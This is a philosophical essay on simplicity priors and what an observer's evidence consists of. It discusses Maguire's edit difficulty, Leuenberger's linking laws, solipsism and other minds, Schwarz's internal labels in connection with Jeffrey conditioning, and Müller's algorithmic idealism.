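Maguire and colleagues take their idea of integration from compressed files. Destroying a tenth of a plain text file loses at most a tenth of the text. Compressing the file as far as possible makes every bit depend on all the others, so no single part of the file can be edited to change just the first word. They think memories are like this. A surgeon who wanted to turn a memory of smelling lemon into one of smelling lavender would find the memory's effects spread through everything else the person remembers.

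They measure this with a quantity called edit difficulty. Let f be the process that turns a stimulus z into its encoded form f(z) in the brain, and let z′ be a similar stimulus. Then

edit difficulty of z = the smallest value of K(f(z) | f(z′)) / K(f(z)), over all similar z′

Edit difficulty is the number of bits needed to produce the lemon memory given the lavender version, divided by the number needed to produce it from nothing. It is 1 if the lavender version doesn't help and close to 0 if it makes the job trivial. A process integrates information if its edit difficulty stays above some fixed positive number for every stimulus.

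No computable process can do that. If a program computes f, we can run f on one stimulus after another until the output matches the lavender memory. That recovers the original stimulus. We then change the lavender in it to lemon and run f again. Apart from the small edit, this recipe has a fixed length. If it takes 10,000 bits and the memory contains a billion, the edit difficulty is at most 0.00001, and it keeps falling as the memories become more complex. Maguire and colleagues conclude that we must either give up the idea that people have integrated consciousness or accept that no language can describe it objectively.

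The proof appears sound, but it depends on a demanding definition, which requires the process to resist editing on every one of infinitely many possible stimuli. A person receives only finitely many stimuli in a lifetime, and a program can always reproduce a finite list of results by storing them. The definition also assumes that two different stimuli never leave the same memory, but people forget most details.

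The largest gap is that edit difficulty measures bits rather than time. Trying every stimulus until one matches could take longer than the age of the universe, so a brain could be impossible for any surgeon to edit and still have an edit difficulty near zero. What we know about memory suggests at most that editing is difficult in practice. Even that is uncertain, since Maguire and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which researchers gave mice a false memory of fear and weakened old fears. Nobody knows the answer to their question of whether someone could come to believe that their toothbrush is green instead of blue with nothing else changing.

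Even if the claim were true, a program could still print one particular Q, because a program can print any finite string. But no computable linking law would work for brains in general. The extraction program would have to store at least part of each experience instead of calculating it from the brain, so a hypothesis that includes a world would lose much of its advantage.

### Experiences too small to need a world

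Leuenberger describes what he takes to be the shortest program for a human experience. It computes the history of the universe from the big bang, finds the right mind in it, works out from the physical events what that mind was computing, and derives Q from those computations. The last two steps make up the linking law.

Leuenberger reaches this result by assuming that the laws of physics are much simpler than a mind, that the mind sits somewhere in a far larger and older universe, that a great many physical events underlie the mind, and that experience results from how the mind functions. But the program can't be the shortest one if Q contains less information than the program does. His example is a small animal with very few neurons. Someone who knew nothing except that animal's experience would have no reason to believe in a universe, because a program that printed the experience directly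 would be shorter.

Some rough numbers show where the limit might lie. Hutter's guess for the length of physics was 16,000 bits, and the coordinates of a brain came to about 340. Nobody has written a linking law, so suppose it takes 50,000. The total is 66,340 bits. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and if each is either active or inactive, a snapshot takes 302 bits. (Whether the worm experiences anything is another matter.)

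Ten snapshots a second would pass the limit in about 22 seconds. But as with any record, the regularities that the world explains must also save more bits than it takes to specify the world and the linking law.

Leuenberger infers that a human experience must meet this condition because he assumes that believing in the universe is rational. Anyone who wants the prior to justify that belief would instead have to show independently that the condition is met. His 2017 paper gave an independent figure for memory capacity, in the range of petabytes, but it was for the whole brain. Restricting the observation to what is conscious excludes most of that information.

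Finney thought an observer-moment would contain at least gigabytes of information, but the true figure could be much lower if Schwitzgebel is right about how little of the visual field we experience sharply. One second of staring at the red wall with an almost empty mind could fall below the limit, because an even expanse of red has a very short description. The prior would then favour a program that contains no wall, eyes or person. A day of experience, full of conversations and familiar streets, is much more likely to need a program that contains a world.

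This problem is smaller for the optic nerves, because even one second of their signals is a long record, and the noise in it has physical causes. Treating conscious experience as the observation, instead of the nerve signals, therefore weakens the case for an external world, at least over short periods.

### Other minds

A friend is standing beside the person at the wall. The friend's voice, shadow and opinions about the paint are part of the person's experience, so a program that explains the experience by simulating a world will normally include the friend's body and brain. Whether the friend has any experiences depends on the linking law.

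A general linking law turns the state of any human brain into an experience. A private law works only for the brain of the person at the wall. The private law can rely on quirks of that brain, such as the exact cells that respond to red, but it has to list them. The general law needs a rule for finding the corresponding cells in anyone. If the list takes 30,000 bits and the rule takes 20,000, the general law is 10,000 bits shorter, but with other numbers the private law could be shorter. A lifelong observation favours the general law in a way that a one-second observation does not, because a person's brain at five differs greatly from the same brain at fifty, and even a private law that covers both has to handle a lot of variety.

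Even if the shortest program contains a general law, it applies that law to only one brain, so it prints the same string whether or not the law also holds for the friend. Adding a line asserting or denying that the friend is conscious would make the program longer without changing its output. Participants in online discussions of Solomonoff's method disagree about whether the prior still favours other minds, because they disagree about whether experience has effects.

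Suppose conscious experience affects behaviour, and people cry out because they are in pain. Then the world program computes pain, however it represents it. The same laws make a friend cry out. Giving the friend's cry a different cause would require an exception for one body, which would make the program longer. On this view, facts about experience follow from facts about the world, so there is no extra law to generalise from one person to another.

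Now suppose experience has no effects. The friend would cry out in the same way without feeling anything, and the world program would be the same length. The person's own pain is in the data, so the program must produce it, but nothing in the data depends on the friend's pain. The person may extend the linking law to the friend because uniform laws are more attractive, but the prior doesn't require it.

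A hypothesis needs bits for the code that reads the experience whether or not experience has effects, just as it needs bits for the code that reads a camera. So some people who think that experience has effects are wrong to claim that the prior supports them just because a linking law that follows from physics should add no bits. If experience has effects, we have a different reason to believe that the friend is in pain. The state that the code picks out in the person's brain helps cause the person's cries, and a state of the same kind helps cause the friend's.

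This reason depends on the assumption that pain has effects, and even if it does, the reason applies only to the structure of experience. A general law that produced the friend's Q would not show whether the friend's red is like Ana's or like Ben's.

### The charge of solipsism

The online post *Solomonoff’s solipsism* argues that Solomonoff's method gives solipsism a probability of 1, because every hypothesis is a single line of states in which each state has one successor. Replies point out that this confuses the sequence a program prints with the computation that produces it. A program could contain simple laws for an eternal universe and still predict that the sequence will soon end, because the camera that supplies the data is about to break.

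LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* makes the milder complaint that the method treats the world as "a sort of qualia factory", a machine for producing experiences. This fairly describes how the method scores hypotheses, but a world that produces experiences can also contain a great deal else.

*Is Solipsism Simple* (2012) recounts that Bertrand Russell admitted in 1912 that solipsism was logically possible but rejected it as less simple than an external world. A cat's hunger between meals is easy to understand if the cat exists while nobody is looking at it, but if it exists only when someone sees it, its appetite seems to grow while there is no cat. The post asks whether Russell was right, since solipsism requires only one mind, which is far fewer entities than one mind plus a universe.

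Program length measures the instructions, not the number of entities they produce. A short program can print an enormous universe, and a small part of its output may take a long program to specify without the rest. In Russell's case, a program that prints only the moments when someone sees the cat has to get the cat's hunger right each time. It can store the hunger for each sighting separately, which makes the program much longer over the years, or it can keep track of the hours since the last meal, in which case something about the cat continues while nobody is looking.

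*Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* applies a similar argument to oneself. Starting from experience alone, its author seems to lose repeatedly at chess and to encounter something better at reasoning about prime numbers and remembering strings of digits and letters. The most straightforward interpretation is that something better at these tasks than the author's own mind exists. A program that generates convincing chess defeats must include code that plays good chess, and that code isn't part of the loser's experience. This is evidence against a universe that contains only the author's conscious mind, but the existence of a chess program falls far short of establishing a physical world with ordinary objects and animals.

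Suppose the shortest program contains a full set of physical laws. An idealist can accept the whole program and interpret the laws as regularities in experience, with no matter behind them. Because the idealist and the physicist have the same program, neither more data nor a different universal machine can separate their views. A person can use the prior to predict that a wall will be there tomorrow and that a friend will complain about its colour. But the prior can't settle whether the wall is made of matter, and it can settle whether the friend's complaint comes with a feeling only if feelings help to cause complaints.

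## Internal labels that stand for sensory signals

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz proposes internal labels that stand for sensory signals. Such a label would be both exact and available to the agent, because an agent can be certain of a label without knowing what it stands for. A record of nerve impulses is exact, but nobody has access to it in raw form. People do have access to their conscious experiences, but they can't write them down exactly. Schwarz arrived at labels through the epistemological question of how a perceptual experience should change a person's degrees of belief.

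The standard answer is conditioning. If the experience teaches someone E, the new probability of any claim A is its old probability given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

After this step E has probability 1, so perception must be able to make E certain. Schwarz looks out of his window and sees rain running into the gutters. The stream could be vodka, and if he had taken that silly possibility seriously beforehand, looking wouldn't have ruled it out. The rain could also come from a film set, or the window could be a very good screen. So E can't be "it is raining", "there is water on the road" or any other ordinary claim about the street.

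Some philosophers have therefore taken E to be a claim about appearances, such as "it looks as if it is raining". But Schwitzgebel's examples suggest that people make mistakes about how things look to them. And if experiences are events in the brain, becoming certain of one seems to require knowledge of the brain that people don't get by looking outside.

### Jeffrey's rule and its missing input

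The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed to do without certainty. Suppose someone glimpses a tablecloth in a dimly lit room and knows that it is either green or blue. The glimpse raises their credence (degree of belief) in green from 0.3 to 0.6 and makes nothing certain. Jeffrey's rule then gives the new probability of any other claim:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | green) × 0.6 + P_old(A | blue) × 0.4

If the green cloth has a 50% chance of having a wine stain and the blue one a 10% chance, the probability of a stain rises from 0.22 to 0.34. In general, if an experience gives new probabilities x₁, …, xₙ to a set of possibilities E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which is true, then

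P_new(A) = Σ P_old(A | Eᵢ) xᵢ

The rule holds only if the experience leaves the probability of A given each Eᵢ unchanged.

Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.6 as given. It doesn't explain how an experience and a person's earlier beliefs together determine the new probabilities. Carnap raised this problem, known as the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule himself and given it up because he couldn't solve the problem. Without a solution, Jeffrey's rule permits almost any change in belief. Schwarz's blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of someone who looks at tea leaves and becomes convinced that the stock market will collapse. Their belief is irrational, but it doesn't violate Jeffrey's rule.

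If each type of experience always produced the same credences, this glimpse would always leave credence in green at 60%. Someone who bought the cloth and was 99% sure that it was green would therefore drop to 60% after a glimpse that favoured green.

Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that each type of experience instead multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Raising the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies its odds by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. The same factor would raise the buyer's credence from 99% to 99.7%, which is sensible. However, Field's proposal fails when someone looks at the same object twice.

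### Looking twice at the same tablecloth

Suppose that the glimpse delivers a certain sensory signal, which has a probability of 0.7 if the cloth is green and 0.2 if it is blue. Bayes' theorem gives the credence in green after one look:

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6

The person looks again from the same spot and receives exactly the same signal. If they treat it as a new, independent piece of evidence, the result is

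(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

Field's factor of 3.5 gives the same figure. A third look would raise the credence to about 0.95, so anyone could become nearly certain of the colour just by looking a few times in bad light. But the second look should leave the credence at about 0.6.

Suppose the uncertainty comes from the lamp. A green cloth produces this signal under 70% of the lamps that might be in the room, and a blue cloth under 20%. The same lamp is still on when the person looks again, so the signal will recur whatever the colour of the cloth. Its recurrence is therefore no evidence about the colour.

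Another person hasn't looked yet but also has a credence of 0.6 in green, because of something a friend said. Both then receive the signal. The first person should stay at 0.6, but the second should move to 0.84, provided that what the friend said had nothing to do with the lamp. So a person's starting credence in green and the signal together don't determine what that person should believe.

The first person's memory of having looked does not let them discount the second look if their beliefs concern only ordinary facts about the world. The memory might be that the cloth "looked somewhat more green than blue". Many different signals fit this description, including one from another angle under another lamp, which would be worth counting separately. To discount the second look, the person has to recognize that it gave the same signal, and none of their ordinary beliefs identifies that signal.

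The two signals don't have to match exactly. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* adds a cat that comes out from under the table between the looks. This makes the second signal different, but it should still hardly affect the credence in green. So the person needs some expectation, given each colour, about which signals are likely to follow which.

The first look also breaks the condition on Jeffrey's rule, because it changes the probability of each lamp given each colour. Before the look, the colour of the cloth was no guide to which lamp was on. Afterwards it is, because a blue cloth could have produced the signal only under a fairly unusual lamp. The rule can still apply, but only to finer possibilities that specify the lighting, the state of the person's eyes and whether they are dreaming. This weakens one of Jeffrey's main reasons for avoiding certainty, which was that nobody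 could find a statement detailed enough to capture an experience.

### A robot that looks for mushrooms

Schwarz next asks how an engineer would solve the problem. Suppose a robot has to find mushrooms using a grid of photoreceptors and a database of probabilities about its surroundings. The photoreceptor signals alone don't determine what is in front of the robot, because a small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a large one further away, and a red cube in white light can produce the same signal as a white cube in red light.

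The engineer could store a fixed set of probabilities for the causes of each signal. If a signal is equally common with small and large cubes, the robot would set the probability of each size to 50% whenever the signal arrived, erasing anything it had already learned about the cube's size.

The robot does better to store the reverse, the probability of each signal given each state of the surroundings, and to combine this with its current beliefs by Bayes' theorem. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (Schwarz 2019) gives the example of an animal that left a snake-like stick in the grass and comes back to check whether the stick is still there. If the animal receives a signal that either a snake or a stick could cause, it should conclude that the stick is there. This is right even if someone has taken the stick and a snake has crawled into its place, because the animal has only the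 signal and its earlier beliefs to go on.

The stored probabilities may also be wrong, so the robot should be able to revise them. The engineer can allow this by adding the signals to the database, alongside mushrooms and cubes. When a signal S arrives, the robot now conditions on S, following the standard rule with S as E.

Schwarz argues that a robot looking for mushrooms doesn't need beliefs about voltages in its own wiring. The database entry for each signal only has to differ from the entries for other signals, so "A", "B" and "C" will do, even though they don't describe the signals. A mapping, which he calls ρ, connects each signal to its label. If the engineer fits new photoreceptors with different electrical outputs, the mapping has to change, but the database can stay as it is.

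### Pairs of worlds and labels

In the finite case, let R be the set of ways the surroundings might be, and let I be a set with one label for each signal. The robot's possibilities are all the pairs ⟨w, i⟩ with w in R and i in I. In the tablecloth example, A is the label for the signal that arrived, and B is a single label for all the others that could have arrived.

| | Label A | Label B | Total |
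| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Blue | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

"The cloth is green" corresponds to the top row, and label A to the left column. When the signal arrives, the robot deletes the right column and divides what remains by 0.35, which gives 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue. Someone who saw only the row totals would see the credence in green move from 0.3 to 0.6 without either color becoming certain, just as Jeffrey described. Jeffrey left out the columns, which supply the input to his rule.

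To handle repeated looks, Schwarz adds a time to each pair, counted from the present. When the signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of "A now", and a moment later of "A one moment ago". If the same lamp is still on, the robot expects a second A equally strongly whether the cloth is green or blue, so after the second A its probability for green stays at 0.6. If a cat appears, a different label arrives, and the robot can have suitable expectations about it too.

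Schwarz calls labels imaginary and ordinary claims real, by analogy with complex numbers. He doesn't think a label has to be true or false. In the table, green with A has a higher probability than blue with A. On his view, this largely reflects the robot's disposition to think green more likely than blue if it received A.

### Why experience would seem non-physical

If the robot learns every physical fact about the tablecloth and the room, it knows which row it is in but may still be uncertain about the column. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the column but may still be uncertain about the row. To the robot, the world seems to have an extra feature that the physical facts don't determine and that perception reveals with certainty. If it could talk, it might well become a dualist, even in an entirely physical world.

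Schwarz thinks people may be in a similar position. Someone who is reading can rule out that they are skiing with icy wind in their face, but not that they are a brain in a vat having the experience of reading. The philosopher David Lewis saw a problem for physicalists like himself. If experiences are brain states, the reader seems to have ruled out being in a different brain state just by having an experience. Lewis objected that "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" and denied that experiences rule out so much. Schwarz keeps the intuition that the reader can rule out skiing, and explains it by labels. The imagined skiing comes with labels incompatible with those the reader has received, so the reader can exclude it without learning any neurophysiology.

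The same idea applies to Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's character who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When someone shows her a red chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of a label but can't tell which of the brain states she has studied goes with it. If someone tells her instead that she will be in a particular brain state tomorrow, she won't know which label to expect. She seems to learn a new fact about the world when she sees red, although she gains only a label.

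Another puzzle is why experiences suit their causes so well. We can imagine a world where looking at a red flower feels the way burning one's fingers feels here, or where everyone's experiences run two hours late, so that people feel asleep while they eat breakfast. Such worlds seem possible but very strange, and Schwarz argues that labels would lead us to expect both reactions. The worlds seem possible because any label can be paired with any state of the world. But perception is useful only if each label is strong evidence for a narrow range of conditions, so the robot must give nearly all the unusual pairings a very low probability from the start, which is why the worlds seem strange.

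### Experience, or only judgements about it

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) distinguishes the hard problem of why and how physical processes give rise to conscious experience from the meta-problem of why we think there is a hard problem. Internal labels are clearly an answer to the meta-problem, but it is less clear that they help with the hard problem.

In the 2018 paper, Schwarz says that he isn't using his model to make direct claims about consciousness. He points out that conscious experience doesn't simply follow the activity of the sense organs. When each eye looks at a different picture, for instance, people tend to see one picture and then the other, even though the pictures stay the same. He speculates that the labels belong to a later stage, after the brain has interpreted the signal.

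By 2019 Schwarz goes further and calls the appearance of special non-physical properties an illusion, but he doesn't conclude that nobody feels pain. Suppose Bob, who lives in a purely physical world, burns his fingers, receives the matching label and says the sentence his community uses in such cases. If pressed, Schwarz would call the sentence true, because Bob is using it as the rules of his language require. In a stricter sense, Schwarz thinks it is neither true nor false, because it doesn't represent the physical world as being any particular way.

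Schwarz's blog post about the paper, also called *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, compares the labels to moral judgements, on the view that such judgements are useful without describing anything. An agent that gave every label a probability of zero could no longer learn from its senses, so it should keep its probabilities for labels even if it knows that nothing in the world makes a label true. A commenter asks why pain couldn't be real in the way chairs are, with physical facts making claims about it true. Schwarz replies that an ideal reasoner could work out the facts about chairs from a complete physical description, but not the labels.

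A dualist can accept the whole story about the robot and add that in people an experience accompanies each label. The story would be the same for a robot that felt nothing, so it explains why people make certain judgements about experience without settling whether they have experiences of the kind they describe. To conclude that special properties are an illusion, Schwarz must also argue that the judgements are poor evidence for them, since labels would produce the judgements anyway. That is a good argument against someone whose only evidence is their inclination to believe in such properties. But a dualist will answer that the evidence is the experience itself, so the dispute returns to what counts as the observation.

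Kammerer (2021), in *Certainty and Our Sense of Acquaintance with Experiences*, raises a different objection to explanations of this type. He doubts that we hold beliefs about our own experiences with any special certainty. Even if we did, he argues, certainty wouldn't explain why we feel directly acquainted with those experiences. For example, people are certain that 7 is a prime number, but that fact doesn't feel present to them the way a toothache does.

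Schwarz can answer the doubt about certainty. As Kammerer notes, Schwarz claims only that agents hold labels with certainty, not that they believe them. Someone can be certain of the label for a desk with 14 pens and still think they see 15. But this answer makes it harder for Schwarz to meet Kammerer's point about acquaintance. If the certainty is in a part of the mind that a person can't consult when counting the pens, it isn't obvious how it produces a vivid sense that the experience is right there.

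### Labels under a simplicity prior

Schwarz doesn't discuss simplicity priors, but his account has an obvious place for one. His model doesn't determine how probable each label should be given each state of the world, so with strange enough starting probabilities, a litmus strip turning red could be strong evidence that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe. Schwarz thinks rational starting probabilities must satisfy some substantive constraints, but he leaves open where these come from. A simplicity prior could supply them. A hypothesis that connects litmus paper to a death in 1601 needs an extra clause, which takes extra bits to encode on any ordinary universal machine.

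In the table, each row would become a hypothesis ν with a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), and each column would become a whole sequence of labels. The filter deletes every column except the one whose sequence has arrived. A hypothesis then has to reproduce a sequence of labels such as 4071, 4071, 88.

The numbers are arbitrary. If someone swapped 4071 and 12 throughout the robot's database and changed the mapping to match, the robot would behave exactly as before. But the sequence would be a different string, possibly with a different complexity. A program that simulates a world must calculate the robot's signals and then convert them into labels using a codebook, which is part of the linking law.

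The codebook is short when there are few possible signals. With 256 possible signals, each label takes 8 bits, and an arbitrary codebook takes about 1,684 bits (the logarithm of the number of ways to order 256 things). Ten thousand signals take 80,000 bits, so a world that explains most of them saves far more bits than the codebook adds. Like the rest of the linking law, the codebook lengthens any hypothesis that includes a world, but it doesn't affect the choice between two theories of physics that share it.

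If there are many possible signals and their labels are assigned at random, a simplicity prior no longer favors hypotheses that include a world. Schwarz's 2019 paper describes an eye with a million receptors, each of which can distinguish ten kinds of light. There are 10^1,000,000 possible signals, so each label takes about 3.3 million bits. Because of noise, hardly any signal would ever occur twice. The program therefore needs a new codebook entry for nearly every signal, and each entry is as long as the label itself. As a result, simulating the world doesn't shorten the program, however long the record gets.

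One way to remove the arbitrariness is to number the labels in order of first appearance. Two looks at the tablecloth followed by one at the cat become 1, 1, 2, whatever the original labels were. But if no signal ever repeats, the string is 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. A program that counts will print this string, which contains no information about a red wall or anything else that was sensed.

Both versions fail because a bare label doesn't preserve any resemblance between signals. Two frames of the same wall that differ in one pixel get labels as unrelated as those of a wall and a volcano. This isn't a problem for Schwarz's agent, because its starting probabilities can connect both frames to the wall. A simplicity prior has to get those connections from short programs, and a program can be short only if the string it prints has regularities. In the comments on his blog post about the 2018 paper,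 Schwarz quotes a reviewer who complained that the paper calls the agent's possibilities a "space" without giving them any structure. He considered this irrelevant to his main points, which seems right for his purposes, but the structure matters a great deal with a simplicity prior.

The 2019 paper does suggest that the labels have some structure, because no brain could store a separate entry for each of 10^1,000,000 signals. Schwarz supposes that the brain first compresses the signals into features such as edges, shapes and colours, and that the labels are positions in a space of these features. Suppose each look has a thousand features, and each feature has one of 256 values. If all the features share a codebook, the codebook again takes only about 1,684 bits, and two similar looks have most of their values in common. A world can then save bits again. But these labels amount to a processed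 sensory record rather than bare tags, and their format matters as it did for the optic nerve.

Even so, whether the record contains labels or signals affects which programs survive the filter. After engineers replace the robot's photoreceptors and adjust the mapping, a program that still uses the old codebook prints the wrong labels and is filtered out, while one that reads the labels from the database survives. A flash caused by an electrode in the visual cortex would probably get a label, but it would not appear in a record of optic nerve signals.

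Internal labels don't reduce the information the extraction program needs to locate the agent. In a January 2026 blog post, Schwarz describes his visual system signalling that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not that Wolfgang Schwarz is a metre from a red wall at a certain minute on 22 January. This is because photoreceptors respond in the same way wherever and whenever light hits them.

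A hypothesis also has to output every label so far. Schwarz's idealised robot stores all its labels, but a person at a given moment has only the current label and whatever traces the earlier ones have left in their brain. A hypothesis about that moment alone would have to reproduce both the current label and those traces.

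## The observer's whole state, at one moment or over a life

The physicist Markus Müller counts everything the observer contains as part of the record, including current signals and traces of earlier ones. In *Law without law*, he compares an observer state to a raw dump of the information in a brain at one moment, scanned in enough detail to capture whatever affects how the brain works. He explicitly includes information the person isn't conscious of.

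Two hypothetical twins, Ida and Vera, have exactly the same experience of the red wall for one second. When Vera was two, a dog bit her beside a similar wall. She can't recall the bite, and it doesn't affect her experience during that second, but it left a trace in her brain that would make her heart race if she heard a bark. If the observation is the conscious experience, any program that prints Ida's also prints Vera's. If it is the observer state, a program for Vera must also produce the trace, and simulating a world in which a dog bit her may be a short way to do that.

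It isn't obvious that the trace is part of Vera's evidence. She couldn't recall the bite if she tried, though she could recall her mother's maiden name. If someone asks her to bet on whether a dog ever bit her, she can only go by how often dogs bite children, while a technician with a good enough brain scan could bet with confidence. Vera therefore couldn't follow a prior that uses the trace. But the trace helps determine what she will feel if a dog barks, so her whole state is a better basis for predicting her next experience than her present experience is.

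Müller is interested in this kind of prediction, and his probabilities don't represent anyone's beliefs. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. Its nervous system may contain signs of the edge that the insect isn't aware of, and Müller counts those as part of its state.

He doesn't say where the brain ends or how fine the scan should be, because he thinks his results don't depend on it. Every finite string counts as the state of some conceivable observer, and most of these observers are nothing like animals. *Algorithmic Idealism* applies the same law to a hard disc, the left half of a mammal's brain and the planet Earth. This generality suits a law of nature, but it doesn't tell Vera which string is hers. (Do the antibodies from a childhood infection belong to it?)

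### A law for the next state

In *Mind before matter*, Müller (2018) does not assume that there is a world, so he needs a law that acts directly on observer states. His example is someone who sees a tile slide off a roof and next sees it fall. The usual explanation, which he gives up, is that tiles fall and that the person's brain is part of the same world as the tile.

The law he chooses is the universal prior. In the version he works out in detail, an observer in state x gains one bit at a time, and the chance that the next bit is a is

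P(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

This is Solomonoff's prediction for the next bit, normalised so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to one. Solomonoff offered it as a way to predict the output of an unknown source. In Müller's theory, no source produces the bits, and the formula gives their actual chances. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022), which discusses the theory from outside, suggests that asking whether the formula is reasonable may be inappropriate, because Müller postulates it directly.

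Müller does give reasons for it. If physics is computable, Solomonoff's method agrees with it in the long run, and the method also gives answers where physics gives none, such as what someone will experience after scientists copy their brain. Müller proposes to extend a successful method to these new cases. But anyone could keep ordinary physics and add a different rule for the new cases, and the result would fit the familiar cases equally well. Müller's best answer is that a single rule for everything is simpler than physics plus an extra rule.

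Müller also has to deal with the choice of universal machine, because a suitable machine can give a single next bit almost any probability between 0 and 1. He counts as predictions only what holds on every universal machine, provided the machine stays the same throughout. He compares this to the move from classical to quantum physics. Classical physics fixes the outcome of an experiment, quantum theory fixes only its probability, and his theory fixes only a family of probabilities.

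This helps with the problem of format. If we swap all the 0s and 1s in the descriptions of states, the chances on a given machine may change, but the family as a whole stays the same. Müller proves this for every computable, reversible recoding that keeps the bits in the order they arrived. The proof doesn't cover a change from a detailed scan to a coarse one, because that change is irreversible.

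### Why regularities last

Without a world, it's unclear why tomorrow should resemble today. Müller's first theorem addresses this using tests, which are programs that answer yes or no about any observer state, such as whether it looks like the state of someone living on a planet. A state passes if the answer is yes, and whenever a state passes, at least one of its two possible successors must pass too. Müller proves that if n states in a row have passed, the chance that the next state fails tends to zero as n grows.

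The proof uses a program that builds an endless string passing at every step. It is always possible to keep passing, so the program can try each bit and keep one that works. Suppose this program is 20 bits long. Ignoring constants, the prior then gives every beginning of that string a probability of at least 2^(−20), so the chance of passing n times in a row is at least about one in a million for every n. That chance is the product of the chances of passing at each step, so it can stay above one in a million only if the chances of failing add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14. The chance of failing can therefore exceed 1% at no more than about 1,400 steps.

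A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how little this settles. Suppose one test checks whether the last bit is a 1, and another checks whether it is a 1 up to the Nth state and a 0 after that. An observer who has seen only 1s and hasn't reached the Nth state has passed both tests every time, but the tests require different bits after that state. Müller replies that the theorem applies only in the long run and that simpler regularities take hold sooner. If N takes 60 bits to specify, the rule that switches starts with 2^(−60) of the weight of the rule that doesn't. The reply is good as long as the universal machine has no special code for the switch.

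### How a world appears

A world is more than a pile of separate regularities, so Müller needs a stronger theorem. Let μ be any computable law that gives probabilities for sequences of bits. According to Solomonoff's theorem, if μ generates the data, the prior's predictions converge to those of μ. Müller reverses this, and *Algorithmic Idealism* calls the result "inverse Solomonoff induction". Now the prior itself generates the data, and its chances still converge to those of μ with probability at least

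2^(−K(μ))

This is because μ gives a total probability of 1 to the set of all infinite histories on which the two sets of predictions converge. The prior gives any set of histories at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so it gives this set at least 2^(−K(μ)).

When the chances do converge, the observer's states behave as if a short program were printing them. The program starts in a simple condition, follows fixed rules, reads random bits and computes much more than the states it prints. An observer could predict well by modelling these other computations. Müller thinks the observer would call them the external world, their rules the laws of nature, and their starting condition the Big Bang. An observer who calculated backwards would find simpler and simpler conditions, including some from before the program had printed anything. That period would seem to be the time before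 the observer's birth.

Like Hutter's pair, this program runs a process and then reads the observer's state from it. Hutter thinks the process explains the observations. But in Müller's theory, the observations follow the prior in any case, and the process is a very useful way to describe the pattern they happen to form.

The theorem in *Law without law* is weaker than the paper's conclusion that observers will, with high probability, find themselves in a world with simple laws. It guarantees a probability of at least 1 in 1,024 for the law "always print 1", which might take 10 bits, but only about 1 in 10^4816 for a physics of 16,000 bits, Hutter's guess for ours. The theory therefore seems to favour observers with far more monotonous lives than ours.

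Müller could answer that the relevant chances are those for an observer whose state is already rich, because dull laws don't fit such a state. But the theory would then not explain how an observer comes to have a rich state. He also says he doesn't know whether the chances are certain to converge to some computable law, though he thinks something weaker may always happen. The theorem guarantees that a program exists, but not that its computation includes anything like a wall. The earlier doubt about whether the shortest programs contain worlds applies here too.

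### Abby and Bambi

If each observer's future depends only on that observer's own state, it is surprising that different observers seem to live in the same world. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), a short version of the theory, discusses this using two observers called Abby and Bambi. (In *Law without law* they are guinea pigs called Alice and Bob.)

Abby lives in an apparent world with computable laws ν, where she meets Bambi. If she could look into his brain, she would find his past observations, and ν would give her the probability of each observation he might make next. For example, she can be almost certain of seeing Bambi watch the sun rise tomorrow. But Bambi's own chance of seeing the sunrise comes from the prior applied to his state, and the postulate doesn't require that chance to match the probability from ν, so in principle it could be close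 to zero.

But if Bambi has collected enough observations, the two probabilities agree. The laws ν and the rule that finds Bambi's state in Abby's world are both computable, so in Abby's world Bambi's observations come from a computable source. By Solomonoff's theorem, the prior's predictions then converge to the probabilities that source gives. Müller calls this the emergence of objective reality. Abby and Bambi share a world in the sense that the same laws correctly predict what each of them will experience.

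They need not agree if Bambi's state is too simple. Müller expects this when the state takes far fewer bits to describe than the laws of Abby's world plus Bambi's location in it, though he doesn't prove it. Suppose Bambi is a roundworm with a state of 302 bits. A program that stores those bits and then continues in some arbitrary way is much shorter than one that contains 16,000 bits of physics, so Abby's physics has little influence on what happens to the worm next. Müller first called a creature a "probabilistic zombie" if what Abby sees happen to it is a poor guide to what will probably happen from its own point of view. He later changed the term to "probabilistic changeling" because he doesn't mean that the creature lacks experiences.

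The agreement is also limited to Bambi's chances and what ν predicts from Bambi's state alone. Suppose Abby can see a dog around the corner that is about to bark, and nothing in Bambi's state indicates this. She can be nearly certain that she will see him hear a bark, but his own chance of hearing one might be one in a hundred, because the postulate makes it independent of everything outside him. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject the postulate, however well it does on average.

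Death is another exception. *Law without law* describes a meteorite that has a 99% chance of killing the second observer, Bambi, so Abby will probably see him die. But the postulate gives every state a successor, so Bambi will go on to some other state. Müller calls this subjective immortality. He can't say which state would come next, and suspects that Bambi would lose most of his memories. This depends little on simplicity, because Müller's formula uses the normalised prior, which gives no probability to the record ending.

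### Does "what will I see next?" have an objective answer?

*Algorithmic Idealism* restates the view in more general terms. It replaces observer states with self states, the patterns that one can be at a given moment, and has two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about an agent at a moment, including what one can infer about its past and future, depends on its self state. The second is that each possible next self state has an objective likelihood, the one a universal method of induction would give it. The postulates don't specify what the self states are or which method of induction to use. Bit strings and the universal prior are now one option, the "bit model", which Müller hopes to replace.

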